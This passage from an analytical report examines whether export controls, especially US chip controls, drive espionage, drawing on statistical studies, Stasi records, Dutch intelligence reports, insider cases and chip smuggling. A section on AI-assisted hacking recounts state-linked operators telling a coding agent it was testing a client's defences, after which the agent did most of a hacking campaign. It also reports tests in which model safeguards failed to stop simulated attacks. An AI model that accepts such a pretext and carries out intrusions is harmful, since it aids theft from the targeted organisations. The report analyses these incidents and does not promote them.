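The estimate is positive in every version, including the one that uses the European Repository of Cyber Incidents, which also covers data thefts by non-state attackers. But the ranges are wide, and the main model is compatible with anything from a 20% increase to a fivefold increase. The sample of 711,044 gives much less precision than its size suggests, because publicly known espionage is so rare that nearly all the observations must be zeros, and a small number of very active pairs supply most of the information.

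### Rivalry and detection

Rivalry has a far larger effect than sanctions in the same model. Its coefficient is 4.937, so strategic rivals have about 139 times as many expected incidents as other pairs, all else equal. Yoo and Lee record rivalry only as a yes or a no, although some rivalries are much more bitter than others. If the bitterest ones lead to both sanctions and spying, part of the estimated sanctions effect is due to rivalry. Small errors in recording rivalry would also matter. If just over 1 per cent of the sanctioned pairs recorded as non-rivals were actually rivals, and none of the unsanctioned ones were, that alone would make sanctions appear to multiply espionage by 2.5 among pairs recorded as non-rivals.

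The residual is meant to detect any hidden cause that distorts the estimate. Adding it hardly changes the result (b falls from 0.948 to 0.927), and its own coefficient is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Yoo and Lee take this as a sign that there is no such cause. But the test is weak because the residual's coefficient is 0.201 with a standard error of 0.741, so there could still be a substantial hidden influence in either direction.

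The method also needs instruments, variables that affect whether a country imposes sanctions but have no other influence on espionage. Yoo and Lee use the previous year's sanctions, voting at the United Nations and trade dependence. They moved democracy to the controls after a test of the instruments. Probably none of the three qualifies. Countries that regularly vote against each other may well spy on each other more, with or without sanctions. The previous year's sanctions are the most troublesome instrument because sanctions usually last for years. They make this year's sanctions easy to predict, so any lasting hostility behind both ends up in the predicted part and hardly shows in the residual. The paper reports no first-stage results that would show how much each instrument contributes.

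Yoo and Lee's estimate rests partly on differences between pairs of countries, such as North Korea and the United States compared with Portugal and Chile. Comparing each pair only with itself over time would have controlled for any lasting hostility between the two countries. Yoo and Lee decided against this because it can introduce its own bias when past espionage influences later sanctions or espionage.

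They acknowledge that many operations never become public, since spies hide their work and companies fear for their reputation. If the same share of operations became public for every country, the multiplier would still be right. But governments probably watch sanctioned countries more closely, and they have more reason to accuse them openly. If one in five operations by sanctioned countries became public, but only one in ten by other countries, sanctions would appear to double espionage even if they had no effect on it.

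Another drawback of the sanctions variable for predicting the effects of chip controls is that it records only whether a country is under export sanctions, not how strict they are. China already counted as sanctioned before October 2022, so the chip controls would not change China's value on this variable. The main data also end in 2020. The European database runs to 2024, but Yoo and Lee give no separate estimate for the years after the chip controls began.

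### The cases of China and North Korea

The same variable also conflicts with the case study of China. The sanctions database lists China as a target of American export sanctions only from 2017, although the United States controlled some exports to it long before. Yoo and Lee describe how recorded Chinese espionage turned towards technology after 2007, when Washington raised the penalties for export violations and began to require licences for more goods with possible military uses. Operation SMN, in 2008, was the first major case of technology theft in their data that they attribute to China, and later operations took data on the F-35 fighter and on drones. Yoo and Lee treat this wave as a response to export controls in the case study, but their statistical model counts it as espionage by a country that was not under export sanctions.

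China could not have bought plans for the F-35 before 2007 either. A stricter rule removes a legal way to get something only if there was one, so thefts of military secrets are weak evidence that countries steal what they can no longer buy. Thefts of commercial technology fit that argument better. According to the case study, Chinese hackers increasingly targeted multinational companies and sensitive military technology after 2017, and targeted individuals' personal data less.

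The fall in recorded Chinese espionage in 2016 is harder to attribute to export controls. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would support hacking to steal intellectual property. Sceptics think the Chinese merely changed their methods and became harder to detect. Either way, Yoo and Lee mention no relaxation of export controls that could account for the fall. The fall suggests that diplomacy, or fear of the consequences of being exposed, can affect the number of known incidents at least as much as trade rules do.

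North Korea has been under American export restrictions since 1955, so the case study cannot compare years with and without sanctions and looks instead at how strict they were. The United Nations asked its members in 2006 to withhold missile technology, but North Korean cyberespionage remained rare until 2012. In 2013 the Security Council allowed member states to withhold any item that might help the weapons programmes, and from 2016 it required them to. Kim Jong Un called in 2013 for the country to "break through the blockade". Between 2013 and 2016 North Korean hackers stole blueprints of the F-15 fighter and internal documents about nuclear power plants, and in 2016 they broke into South Korean defence companies, including the shipbuilder Daewoo.

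The timing fits the theory that restrictions drive theft, but North Korea's weapons programme could have caused both the restrictions and the theft. The Security Council passed the 2016 resolution in response to the country's fourth nuclear test, and a country building missiles and warheads wants foreign technology whether or not it is under sanctions. North Korea's hackers may also have become more skilled. American University's *William Akoto, Cyber Conflict as Statecraft* (2026), a summary of the political scientist's work, reports that persistent state hacking depends on advanced capabilities that take long investment to build, and that openness to trade did not reliably predict it. Once states begin such campaigns they rarely scale them back, so relaxing a control might not reverse an increase in hacking that the control had caused.

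After 2016 North Korea also began stealing money on a large scale. Yoo and Lee describe attacks on banks and cryptocurrency exchanges, and a 2024 US government advisory says that the North Korean group Andariel funds its espionage with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Sanctions deprive North Korea of income as well as goods, and stolen cryptocurrency replaces that income and can buy smuggled equipment. Money is also useful without factories or engineers, which makes it attractive to steal for a country with little advanced industry. China has large export earnings and far more capable engineers, so the chip controls leave it short of particular machines rather than cash. North Korea's thefts support the general idea that a sanctioned state steals what it lacks, but they are poor evidence for what Chinese laboratories or intelligence services will do about AI.

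### Spying between similar economies

Akoto (2024), in *Who spies on whom?*, studied pairs of countries around the world and compared the complexity of the products each country makes. He found that the further apart two countries are in this respect, the less likely they are to attempt cyber economic espionage against each other. This suggests that the countries that depend on foreign technology are not the most likely to steal it. He argues that countries steal information they can use. An aircraft maker's secrets, for example, are much more useful to a country with its own aircraft industry than to one that mainly exports coffee.

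Yoo and Lee included a similar measure, the difference between two countries' economic complexity scores, and only partly confirmed Akoto's finding. In their main model, a larger difference is associated with less espionage, as Akoto would expect, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect (−0.302, standard error 0.228). With the European database, the estimate is statistically significant (−0.240, standard error 0.096), and each additional point of difference is associated with about 21 per cent fewer incidents. Yoo and Lee suggest that similarity matters most to private companies, which can put a competitor's secrets to immediate use.

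In a later article for a general audience, *Blocking Exports and Raising Tariffs is a Bad Defense Against Cyber Espionage*, Akoto argues that cutting economic ties will not protect American secrets and may make Chinese agencies work harder to steal what China can no longer buy. He concedes that dependence on imports gives countries some motive to steal, but considers industrial similarity a stronger predictor of theft. His example is SolarWorld, an American solar panel maker whose trade secrets hackers stole in 2012, while China was building up its own solar industry.

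The first half of this conclusion follows fairly well from his study. If rivalry between similar industries drives espionage, a tariff or an export ban leaves the motive in place. The second half goes beyond what he measured, because he compared countries with similar and dissimilar products and did not track what happens when one country restricts exports to another. He relies instead on two historical cases. South Africa covertly obtained nuclear weapons technology under sanctions in the 1980s, and Israel sought military technology by clandestine means under the arms embargoes of the 1960s. A fair test would also need to include embargoed countries that did not turn to covert means, and countries that stole technology without being under an embargo.

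His own finding could imply either less or more espionage under chip controls. If the controls hold back China's chip industry, the two economies become less alike and espionage should fall. If they push China to build its own complete chip industry, the economies become more alike and Chinese companies can use more of what they steal. CSIS says the controls have spurred China's drive to make its own chips, which would favour the second outcome, but an industry takes years to build and any effect on espionage would be just as slow.

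Akoto's earlier paper, *International trade and cyber conflict* (2021), distinguished exchanges of different kinds of goods, such as machines for raw materials, from exchanges within one industry, such as cars for cars. More trade of the first kind was associated with more state cyberattacks, and more of the second kind with fewer. Trade within an industry usually takes place between similar economies, which spy on each other most in the 2024 study. Both results could hold if similar economies have more reason to spy but trade between them restrains it. Cutting that trade would then increase spying, as Akoto now argues. This hypothesis is reasonable, but neither study tests it directly.

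### East German espionage under the Western embargo

The Cold War offers a longer record of an embargo and the theft that accompanied it. After the Second World War, Western governments coordinated restrictions on exports to the communist countries through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). The governments first restricted arms and weapons technology, then gradually added industrial goods with possible military uses. Soviet thefts in these years often led to technical dead ends, according to The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth?* (2017).

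The data on East Germany are much better, because a database of its foreign intelligence service survived the fall of the Berlin Wall. It lists 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information that informants in the West delivered between 1968 and 1989. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, a working paper by the economists Glitz and Meyersson (2017), describes this espionage as largely a response to the embargo. The service, part of the Ministry for State Security (Stasi), had a department for machine building and "embargo goods". Companies sent it lists of what they wanted. In November 1986 the head of the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena requested documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip, and in 1988 several informants supplied technology for it.

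The yearly totals allow a rough check of that explanation. Informants delivered 12,145 items in 1971, 6,740 in 1979 and 15,658 in 1988. Western efforts to stop the transfer of technology intensified after Ronald Reagan became president in 1981. As the substitution theory predicts, deliveries more than doubled between 1979 and 1988, while the embargo grew stricter. But the rise had begun by 1980, and East Germany had other reasons to want more, since its leaders had decided in the 1970s to make the country a leader in computing and were investing heavily in microchips. The totals also count only what informants managed to deliver, and may have grown because the Stasi recruited more of them.

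Glitz and Meyersson tried to measure what the theft was worth. They sorted 151,627 of the items into 16 industries using the keywords that Stasi evaluators had attached to them. For each industry they estimated total factor productivity, the part of output not explained by the amount of labour and capital. They then tested whether West Germany's productivity lead shrank more over three years in industries for which the Stasi had received more information, relative to output, in the previous three years. They accounted for patent applications, the initial size of the lead, permanent differences between industries and events that affected all industries in a given year.

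In the working paper's estimate, an industry with one standard deviation more stolen information closed its productivity gap with West Germany by an additional 6.9 percentage points. The Stasi may have directed its spies to industries that were about to change anyway, so the economists looked separately at information that could be predicted from the informants already in place in 1970, and at the information lost when productive informants stopped reporting, often perhaps because they retired or changed jobs. Both approaches gave larger effects than the simple comparison. The stolen information also had no clear relation to how West German productivity developed relative to 18 other countries, which suggests that the result does not just reflect events in West German industry.

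Glitz and Meyersson (2020, published version) estimate that East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War without the espionage. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) restates this as productivity about 15 per cent higher with espionage than without (1 ÷ 0.867 = 1.15), and puts the return at roughly 10 billion euros a year. The earlier working paper's estimate was only about 6 per cent. The direction of the effect seems secure, but its size depends a good deal on the method.

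A very small part of the material accounted for most of the benefit. Stasi evaluators graded about 40 per cent of the items and called 2.8 per cent of those "very valuable". In the working paper, these items had by far the largest effect on productivity, while the many average items had no detectable effect. Items with low grades also seemed to help, so the evaluators' judgement was not perfect. Most reports probably contained little that was both new and usable to East German engineers. For AI, this means that the number of thefts is a poor measure of the damage, since one copied file might matter more than hundreds of stolen documents.

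The benefit also depended on how advanced the East German industry already was. The same amount of information had about twelve times as much effect in industries with the smallest gap to West Germany as in those with the largest, where the effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Glitz and Meyersson think engineers near the frontier understood what they received and could use it in their own production. This agrees with Akoto's account of why similar economies spy on each other. It is also worrying for those protecting AI companies from theft, because Chinese laboratories, which publish models only months behind the best American ones, are in the same position as the East German industries that gained most from stolen information.

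Espionage helped East German industries about equally whether imports were scarce or comparatively plentiful. If stolen technology had mainly replaced imports, it should have helped most in the industries that had the greatest difficulty importing. The economists suggest that two effects may have cancelled out. Scarce imports made secrets more necessary, but they also deprived engineers of the machines and parts needed to use them. Chip controls could work in the same way, giving a laboratory more reason to steal training methods but leaving it without the chips to apply them.

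Despite these gains, East German companies later applied for fewer patents where more stolen information had arrived. An increase of one standard deviation in stolen information was associated with about 0.16 fewer applications per million euros of output, compared with an average of 0.31. Espionage apparently replaced some of the country's own research. A government that responds to export controls with theft may therefore delay the independence it says it wants, although patents are an imperfect measure of research in a planned economy.

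### The limits of copying

About two thirds of the stolen information that Glitz and Meyersson could assign to an industry went to electronics and computing, yet East Germany fell further behind in that field. They estimated in 2017 that West German productivity there was 376 per cent higher than East German productivity in 1972 and 416 per cent higher in 1989, and that the lead would have grown to 562 per cent without espionage. East Germany's intelligence service had informants throughout West German industry, but its theft only slowed the country's decline in a field that was changing quickly.

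Gilli and Gilli (2018) make a similar argument about weapons in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*. Before the First World War, Germany could build a battleship comparable to the British *Dreadnought*, whereas China has struggled to build jet fighters as good as American ones. In their view, technology has become so complex that imitation no longer saves time or money. A copied design leaves out much of what makes a modern aircraft work, including the experience of the people who found and corrected its faults.

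In War on the Rocks, they write that a modern fighter runs on millions of lines of software, and that at a rate of 5.9 defects per thousand lines, each million would contain 5,900 defects. In *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019), a reply to a critic, they add that even a 0.1 per cent chance of engine failure is too high for a single-engine aircraft. A thief who copies 99 per cent of such an aircraft correctly may still end up with one that is unsafe to fly.

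The critic pointed to ways technology spreads that Gilli and Gilli hardly discuss. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) suggests that the legal arms trade, in which the seller helps the buyer set up production, may pass on more technology than hacking does. If so, an export control can slow a rival down even when it provokes more theft, because the rival loses its better source of technology.

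These historical studies concern products that the thief has to make himself. Their findings carry over to chip designs, and to methods for training a frontier model, since stolen documents would leave out much that researchers know from trial and error. But a thief can run stolen model weights as they are, so the findings hardly apply to them, and the studies probably understate what a single successful theft could yield in AI.

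### The costs to the victims

Estimates of victims' losses from espionage are scarcer than the large sums in political speeches suggest. American University's *Buried in the Ground* (William Akoto and Trey Herr, 2026) stresses that direct losses are difficult to quantify, and that damage to reputation, interrupted work and strategic weakness are even harder to quantify. The most systematic attempt for American companies is a March 2026 draft, *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, for which Kao and Tadepalli collected 164 publicly known cases from court files, government announcements, news reports and security firms. They attribute 129 of the cases to China. The semiconductor industry was the most frequent target.

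They compared companies that had suffered a theft with others in the same narrow industry, before and after the espionage began. Within five years, the victims' revenue had fallen by about 40 per cent relative to the others. Their spending on research and development fell by a similar proportion, though more gradually, and that estimate is less certain. Thirty-eight of the attempts had failed, usually because someone caught the thief before the information reached its destination, and those companies showed no such decline. The difference between successful and failed thefts is statistically significant for revenue but not for research spending.

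This is good evidence that the thefts themselves did harm, but Kao and Tadepalli acknowledge that a badly run company may be both easier to rob and more likely to decline for other reasons. They found no significant differences between the two groups before the espionage. They can also study only cases that were detected and made public, which may differ from the rest. In over half the cases in their sample, the target was one of the three largest listed companies in its industry.

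The damage was greatest in industries that spend relatively little on research. Kao and Tadepalli suspect that a stolen secret does more harm where a business relies on a few established technologies for many years, and less where everyone's technology is soon out of date, as in AI. By this reasoning, a company that has one model's weights stolen may lose less revenue than a paint maker that has its formulas stolen, since customers will want the next model anyway. Lost revenue doesn't include the harm from misuse of the stolen model, which falls mostly on people outside the company.

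The results for whole industries are less certain. American exports in the affected sectors fell by 40 per cent over ten years and world exports by 10 per cent, yet Chinese companies did not visibly gain market share abroad. Chinese exports rose even in sectors where the thefts had failed, so it is hard to say how they would have developed without successful thefts. China may also have used what it stole to replace imports at home, which export figures would not show.

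The study does not examine what caused the thefts, but 88 per cent of the industries that thieves targeted make goods with both civilian and military uses, compared with 47 per cent of all industries. Export controls mostly cover such goods. This pattern would arise if controls pushed buyers towards theft, but also if governments want militarily useful technology more than other technology, which is why other governments control it.

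Kao and Tadepalli expected the victims to become more guarded but found hardly any sign of it. The companies kept patenting with inventors in China, did not hire fewer Chinese graduates in technical subjects relative to their revenue, and stayed in the Chinese market. Kao and Tadepalli also searched more than 16,000 features of the language managers used with investors and found two differences, both in style. None of these measures covers spending on computer security, so the companies may have protected their systems better without changing whom they worked with.

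## What intelligence services and security firms have reported since 2022

The main data in the Yoo and Lee study end in 2020, before the United States introduced its chip controls. Public evidence for later years comes mostly from security companies, intelligence services and criminal courts. They report extensive espionage against chip companies, and some link it to export controls, but they publish little that would let an outsider check the link.

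### Phishing against Taiwan's chip industry

The clearest reported increase is in Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced processors. *Phish and Chips*, a July 2025 report by the American email security company Proofpoint, describes three hacking groups that the company attributes to the Chinese state. Between March and June 2025, the groups sent people in and around Taiwan's chip industry phishing emails, which are meant to trick the recipient into opening a harmful file or revealing a password. Proofpoint had previously seen only sporadic attacks on the sector. One of its researchers told Reuters that the hackers had targeted about 15 to 20 organisations.

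One group posed as a graduate student looking for work. It wrote from hijacked Taiwanese university accounts to recruiters at companies that make, package and test chips. The attached job application installed a backdoor, a program that lets an outsider control the computer. Another group invented an investment firm and approached bank analysts who follow the Taiwanese chip industry. The third sent fake security warnings to a chip company to steal login details.

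Some of the emails seem to have worked. Proofpoint saw the hackers who had approached the analysts use a backdoor to look around target machines and install remote-control software on those that interested them. Proofpoint does not identify the machines or report that the hackers took anything, and no victim has publicly reported a theft.

Proofpoint thinks the campaigns probably reflect China's wish to make its own chips, particularly given American and Taiwanese export controls. It infers this from the choice of targets, which only partly supports it. A chip designer or an equipment supplier may well hold technology that China can no longer buy. A bank analyst knows about orders, investment plans and finances, which would help a government plan its industrial policy, but no export rule had restricted that information.

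The timing is also ambiguous. BIS tightened its chip rules in December 2024, three months before the first of these campaigns. But the group that sent the fake security warnings had already targeted the same company in November 2024, and a fourth group had written to legal staff at a Taiwanese chip organisation that October. Taiwan didn't put Huawei and SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, on its own export control list until June 2025, so that measure can't have started the campaigns.

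Some of the increase may come from a change in methods. According to Proofpoint, many established Chinese groups have moved from phishing to attacking routers, firewalls and similar devices, while new groups have taken up phishing. Proofpoint scans email, so it sees much more phishing than attacks on devices. Even so, it saw a fairly constant number of attacks on governments and defence companies while those on chip companies rose. This suggests a particular interest in chips, whatever the reason. China's embassy in Washington told Reuters that China opposes all forms of cyberattack.

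### The Dutch services' reports

The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only company that makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. The country's two intelligence services, the civilian AIVD and the military MIVD, each publish a report every spring on the previous year. These reports cover the same threat over a period in which the rules changed several times.

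In April 2023 the AIVD's director, Erik Akerboom, called China the biggest threat to Dutch economic security. Security Management's *China is grootste bedreiging voor economische veiligheid* quotes him on China's pursuit of "unique knowledge" such as ASML's, and lists hacking, hidden investments, illegal exports and insiders among China's methods. He told the Associated Press (2023) that the Chinese try to steal Dutch technology every day. The MIVD named the chip industry among China's main Dutch targets in 2022, and judged that China was probably seeking space technology partly by evading export restrictions.

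These warnings concerned a year when the Netherlands did not generally require licences for chipmaking machines one tier below EUV, although it had withheld a licence for EUV machines since 2019. Ministers told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, in March 2023 that controls were coming. The rule on advanced chipmaking equipment took effect on 1 September, according to later answers to the Tweede Kamer.

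A year later the MIVD listed much the same Chinese methods. BusinessLIVE's *Spy agency says Chinese hackers are targeting Dutch hi-tech industries* (2024) quotes the service on hacking, company insiders, acquisitions and the evasion of export restrictions. The MIVD also listed taking products apart to learn how they work (reverse engineering) when the technology needs no export licence, so China was copying technology it could still buy as well as seeking restricted technology.

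In its report on 2024, the MIVD wrote that as investment screening and export controls make it harder to acquire technology openly, the risk of illegal and covert acquisition grows. The AIVD (2026), in its report on 2025, described this as already happening. It wrote that the more the Netherlands and the European Union protect unique knowledge against legal but unwanted acquisition, the more states turn to covert means and mount intelligence operations to get it.

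This is almost exactly what the incentive model predicts when the legal alternative gets worse. But the passage contains no country names, cases, figures or dates. Its examples of open acquisition are partnerships, investments and takeovers, which export controls mostly do not regulate. The AIVD mentions export restrictions separately, saying that its investigations in 2025 produced information about evasion of the restrictions, disguised investments and the theft of trade secrets. The claim would apply equally to a Dutch company that rejects a Chinese buyer because of investment screening and to one that fails to get an export licence.

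The services may have good evidence that they cannot publish. The AIVD has no obvious reason to exaggerate a drawback of export controls, since it says in its report on 2024 that it advises ministries on developing them and that they can stop some unwanted transfers. But both services want broader legal powers, and a growing threat strengthens their case. Neither claims that China now obtains more Dutch technology in total than before the controls, and the AIVD says that the two services foiled several attempts in 2025.

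The China chapter of the MIVD's *Openbaar jaarverslag 2025* (2026) no longer mentions semiconductors, which the previous year's chapter discussed at some length. This omission does not show that the spying has stopped. Cursor, the news site of Eindhoven University of Technology, reports in *AIVD continues to warn against knowledge theft* that the AIVD still gives semiconductors as an example of the knowledge other countries want. Tom's Hardware's *Government-funded Dutch report rates chip sector at very high risk* describes a separate study that takes a similar view of Chinese interference.

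The services give more detail about Russia, which responded to stricter rules mainly by rerouting trade. After Western countries tightened their sanctions, Russia bought restricted goods through the United Arab Emirates, Turkey, Kazakhstan and China, according to the MIVD's report on 2024. It also obtained technology for its arms industry through established trade in civilian nuclear technology, which Western governments had hesitated to restrict. Russia's services continued to spy on Western technology, but the MIVD does not say whether the sanctions increased this spying.

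The Netherlands may soon close another legal route. Cursor reports that the government has been working since 2022 on a law to screen master's students and researchers in sensitive fields. Universities oppose it because they fear isolation and high costs. If the AIVD is right, such a law would lead China to covertly recruit more people who already have access to the knowledge. This prediction can't be tested yet because the government has not submitted the bill.

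After the AIVD's report on 2022, China accused the Dutch authorities of having a Cold War mentality and promoting a false story about a Chinese threat, according to CISO Community's *Offensive cyber ops continue to increase*.

### Insiders at chip companies

Court cases and company disclosures usually date thefts better than intelligence reports do. They show that several of the best-known thefts by employees began before the controls that might seem to have prompted them.

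| Company | When | What happened | Controls at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | About 2014 | Employees in California took trade secrets to a new company, XTAL | Nine years before the Dutch rule |
| Samsung | From 2016 | A former manager took memory chip technology to the Chinese company CXMT | Six years before the US chip controls |
| Samsung | 2018–2019 | A former executive used factory plans to prepare a copy in Xi'an, according to prosecutors | Three years before the US chip controls |
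| SK Hynix | 2022 | A Chinese employee printed thousands of pages of technical documents before joining Huawei | After the US restrictions on Huawei, shortly before the wider chip controls |
| ASML | Disclosed in February 2023 | An employee in China took data about the company's technology | After the US chip controls, before the Dutch rule |
| TSMC | Charged in August 2025 | Employees passed secrets of its newest process to a former colleague at a Japanese supplier, according to prosecutors | After the US chip controls, which did not cut Japan off |

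People disagree most about how to interpret the oldest case. Computable, a Dutch technology magazine, writes that Chinese spies stole ASML's secrets on a massive scale in 2014. In 2019, Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, rejected the idea of a national conspiracy and blamed a handful of the company's own employees in Silicon Valley. If he was right, this was industrial espionage between companies, with no state behind it. In either case, the theft took place years before the Netherlands restricted the machines in question.

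The two Samsung cases reached the courts only after the chip controls had begun. South Korean prosecutors charged the former executive in June 2023, and he denied the accusations. They charged the former manager in early 2024, and a court sentenced him to seven years in prison in 2025. Counting cases by the date of the charges would place two serious thefts soon after October 2022, although the conduct began in 2016 and 2018, when Chinese companies could still buy most of the equipment for making memory chips. They lacked the experience to use it well, and no manufacturer wanted to sell that experience to a future competitor.

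The SK Hynix case fits the substitution theory better. The United States restricted sales to Huawei in 2019, and in 2020 it stopped foreign factories from using American tools to make chips for the company. Huawei then had a strong reason to learn to make chips in China. The employee moved to Huawei in June 2022, and a South Korean court later convicted her. But Chinese companies had recruited engineers from their competitors long before the restrictions, and her conviction for what she took doesn't show why Huawei might have wanted it.

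ASML said in 2023 that the employee in China might have broken export control rules by taking the data. Controls can increase the number of recorded offences by definition. Once technical data require a licence, an employee who would previously have committed only a breach of contract or theft of trade secrets also commits an export offence.

In the case that best matches a theft to a restriction, a Dutch court in July 2025 sentenced a Russian engineer who had worked at ASML to three years in prison for passing information about chip manufacturing to Russia despite European sanctions. Russia had lost most of its legal access to such technology and had little industry of its own. In the TSMC case, by contrast, the supplier Tokyo Electron could lawfully do business with TSMC and faced no export ban. Prosecutors said the aim was to help Tokyo Electron win equipment orders, so competition alone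 can explain some thefts.

South Korea is one of the few countries with yearly figures on leaks of chip technology. Its trade ministry counted three detected leaks abroad in 2019, six in 2020, five in 2021, nine in 2022 and fifteen in 2023. The number rose substantially after October 2022, but it had already tripled between 2019 and 2022. The counts are small enough that one investigation can change them noticeably, and they record when the authorities detected a leak, which may be years after it happened.

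The South Korean police publish a separate count of technology leaks abroad in all industries. They recorded 12 cases in 2022, 22 in 2023 and 27 in 2024, but 21 of the 2023 cases came from a special campaign against such leaks that ran from February to October that year. Taiwan's Investigation Bureau said in March 2025 that it had investigated about a hundred cases of illegal recruitment by Chinese companies since the end of 2020. It has given only this cumulative figure, so it is unclear whether such cases became more frequent.

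Employees are a particular problem for export controls because they can pass on much of what they know without shipping anything. All About Industries' *Export Controls only Partially Protect Europe's Chip Know-How* describes a study that lists the loss of knowledge through staff, hacking and economic pressure as the main dangers to the chip sector. If controls make machines harder to buy, the people who can build or repair them become more valuable, and a Chinese company can often hire them legally.

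### Other reasons for rising counts

The number of known incidents depends on how hard the authorities look for them. The AIVD said in its report on 2023 that it needed to intensify its investigations of China to protect the country properly. A temporary law that took effect in 2024 let the Dutch services make better use of hacking and intercepting cable traffic, and they had almost fully implemented it by the end of 2025. In May 2025 the Netherlands also criminalized more forms of espionage. These changes could increase the number of known cases even if China's activities stayed the same.

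A large share of operations goes undetected, so a small improvement in detection can raise the counts substantially. The MIVD estimates that the Dutch and their partners detect only a limited part of Chinese hacking against Dutch interests. If a service detects 5 of 100 operations in one year and 8 of 80 in the next, its count rises by 60 per cent even though the actual number of operations falls by a fifth.

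Investigators can also discover an operation long after it began. According to the AIVD, the Chinese group Salt Typhoon worked unnoticed inside telecommunications companies for almost two years. A break-in that started before a new export rule can therefore be counted among those that came after the rule, much like the Samsung thefts.

Another problem is that security companies mainly see attacks on their own customers. If more chip companies buy protection after a well-publicised attack, the provider will record more attacks on the sector. Proofpoint does not say how many Taiwanese chip companies it protected before and after March 2025, so readers can't tell how much of the increase this explains. Security companies also benefit when potential customers think the danger is growing, although this is no reason to doubt the particular emails Proofpoint describes.

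Investigators usually have to infer the motive. When a flaw in widely used software becomes known, Chinese groups may exploit it within hours or days, and the MIVD says one such campaign can affect tens of thousands of organisations. A chip company among the victims may have been hacked only because it used a firewall with the flaw. The hackers might search its files for technology afterwards, but the number of victims would not show whether that was their original purpose.

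Even where hackers clearly wanted chip technology, the controls may not be the reason. China set up a national investment fund for semiconductors in 2014, and its *Made in China 2025* programme of 2015 called for much greater self-sufficiency. China therefore had a reason to acquire foreign chip technology before 2022, and would still have had one without US export restrictions, though the controls probably made self-sufficiency more urgent, as Proofpoint suggests.

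China's capacity for hacking has grown as well. According to the AIVD's report on 2024, Chinese services and hacking groups increasingly hand work to commercial companies that supply equipment, software and ways to disguise the origin of an attack, which lets them attack more often. The Chinese army reorganised its hacking units in 2024, and the MIVD now thinks China has probably caught up with the United States in offensive hacking. More hackers with better tools would break into more chip companies even if their orders stayed the same.

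### Hacking with AI as a rival explanation

AI models have started to reduce the human work that an attack requires. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group had used its coding agent, a model that can carry out programming tasks on its own, in a hacking campaign. Anthropic linked the group to the Chinese state with high confidence. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the operators told the model it was testing a client's defences. The model then did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the practical work, including finding weaknesses, collecting passwords and sorting the stolen data.

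The campaign had about thirty targets and succeeded against only a few. The model's output sometimes included exaggerated or made-up findings, so people had to check it. The tools were mostly ordinary open-source programs, but the number of attacks a small team could run at once was new.

In March 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported tests of AI models on a realistic simulation of an attack on a company's network. One full attempt cost about £65. None of the publicly available models completed the attack, but the best one completed more than half the steps, nearly six times as many as the best model eighteen months earlier. The centre noted that current models made enough noise for defenders to notice them fairly easily. A real operation also needs people to choose the targets, hide the attack's origin and use what it finds.

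By July 2026 models could finish such an attack. British and American government testers had several models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about twenty hours. The strongest closed models completed it in six or seven of ten attempts, after testers switched off their outer safeguards. Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed it once in ten attempts and reached step 17 on average. If each attempt with Kimi K3 cost the same £65, that success rate would put the average cost of a complete break-in at about £650. The simulated network was weakly defended, so this estimate does not apply to a well-protected chip company.

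In the incentive model, k is the cost of an operation, so cheaper attacks lower it. In the first row of the earlier table, the net gain is 2. If k falls from 5 to 1 and nothing else changes, the gain rises to 6. The table gives the same result for a stricter chip control that leaves the loot with most of its value. Cheaper attacks and stricter chip controls have both been at work since 2025, and an observer could not distinguish their effects by the number of attempts alone.

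Easier hacking and chip controls should affect which targets hackers choose in different ways. Easier hacking makes every target more attractive, whereas a chip control should mainly increase attacks on the restricted technology by the countries that have lost access to it. The campaign that Anthropic disclosed looks more like a result of easier hacking, since its targets included financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies as well as technology companies. A useful study would compare attacks on chip companies with attacks on similar companies without controlled products, before and after each change in the rules. None of the Dutch reports makes this comparison, and Proofpoint's remark that it saw other targets attacked about as often as before is only a rough substitute.

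AI does not explain all the reported cases. The operators whom Proofpoint watched in Taiwan made typing errors in their commands, which suggests that people typed them, though AI might still have helped write the emails. AI is even less likely to explain the insider cases, most of which began before such tools existed. AI-assisted hacking therefore mainly makes it harder to interpret attacks since the second half of 2025, and it will matter more as the models improve.

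The group in Anthropic's report used an American company's model for espionage, which also complicates the case for controls on the models themselves. A rule that keeps foreign hackers away from the best models makes their attacks harder, but also gives their governments a stronger reason to steal those models. Such a rule hinders hackers less as open-weight models improve, because they can run those models on their own machines. In the July tests, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

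## Smuggling, chip tracking and spying on the enforcers

Since 2022, Chinese companies that could not legally import the chips they wanted have often obtained the same technology without stealing secrets, by buying smuggled servers, renting machines abroad and ordering processors from foreign factories under false pretences. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, TSMC made nearly three million parts for Huawei's AI processors on orders from Sophgo, a Chinese design company that passed the parts off as its own.

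### The scale of smuggling

Smugglers hide the real buyer, usually behind a front company in a country that may import the chips. The House committee lists these American prosecutions, in which most of the charges are still unproven:

| Charges | Goods | Alleged method |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025, ALX Solutions | Chips worth tens of millions of dollars | At least 21 shipments through Singapore and Malaysia |
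| November 2025, Janford Realtor | Nvidia chips, financed by $3.89 million from China | A Florida property company as the front |
| December 2025, Operation Gatekeeper | H100 and H200 chips worth at least $160 million | Workers relabelled the chips with an invented brand and declared them as "adapters" |
| March 2026, Super Micro | Servers worth $2.5 billion | Dummy servers and forged documents to deceive auditors |
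| March 2026, Thai front companies | 750 servers worth $170 million | An attempted order from a Californian manufacturer |

By November 2026 the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six investigations, according to dpa-AFX's *US Govt. Confirms Investigating Megaspeed Over Chip Exports*. The Department of Justice alleges that the Florida scheme began in September 2023, less than a year after the first chip controls.

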